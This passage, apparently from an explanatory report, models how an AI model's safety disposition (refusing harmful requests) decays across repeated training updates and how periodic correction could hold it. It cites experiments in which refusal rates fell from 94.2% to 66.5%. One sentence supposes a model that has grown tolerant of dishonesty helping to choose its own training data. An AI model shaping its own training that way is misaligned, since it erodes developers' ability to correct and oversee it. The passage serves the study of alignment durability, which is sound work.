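The table also shows what happens if the developer makes a correction every 34 updates (about once a week), each time restoring 90% of what is missing.

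| Kept at each update | Left after a year without correction | Lowest level with weekly correction |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 17% | 96% |
| 99% | 0.000002% | 69% |

Without correction, the disposition declines modestly at 99.99% retention and is lost altogether at 99%. With weekly correction, it survives in all three cases, though at 99% it falls by almost a third before each correction.

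The calculation assumes that each update removes the same fraction of what is left, regardless of what happened before. Real losses might slow down if the most fragile behaviour went first, or partly reverse, as Mistral's did. They might also speed up, for example if a model that had become more tolerant of dishonesty helped choose its own training data.

Correction also works only if the developer notices the loss. A test of a few thousand cases would usually miss a loss of 0.01%, so the developer would also need to compare the model with a much older copy.

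The experiments can't provide a realistic value for *k*. Averaged over the six task orders, the share of harmful requests that Llama did not comply with fell from 94.2% to 66.5% over three tasks, equivalent to keeping about 89% after each task. But training on 5,000 examples from a new subject differs a lot from one of Cursor's updates, and the same model showed no measurable loss when trained with distillation.

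The longest of these training sequences had six stages, and every model trained except GPT-3.5 Turbo had at most 9 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that larger models forget less, so a leading model might lose less at each update. Estimating how much it would lose over a year would require a sequence hundreds of times longer than any of these.
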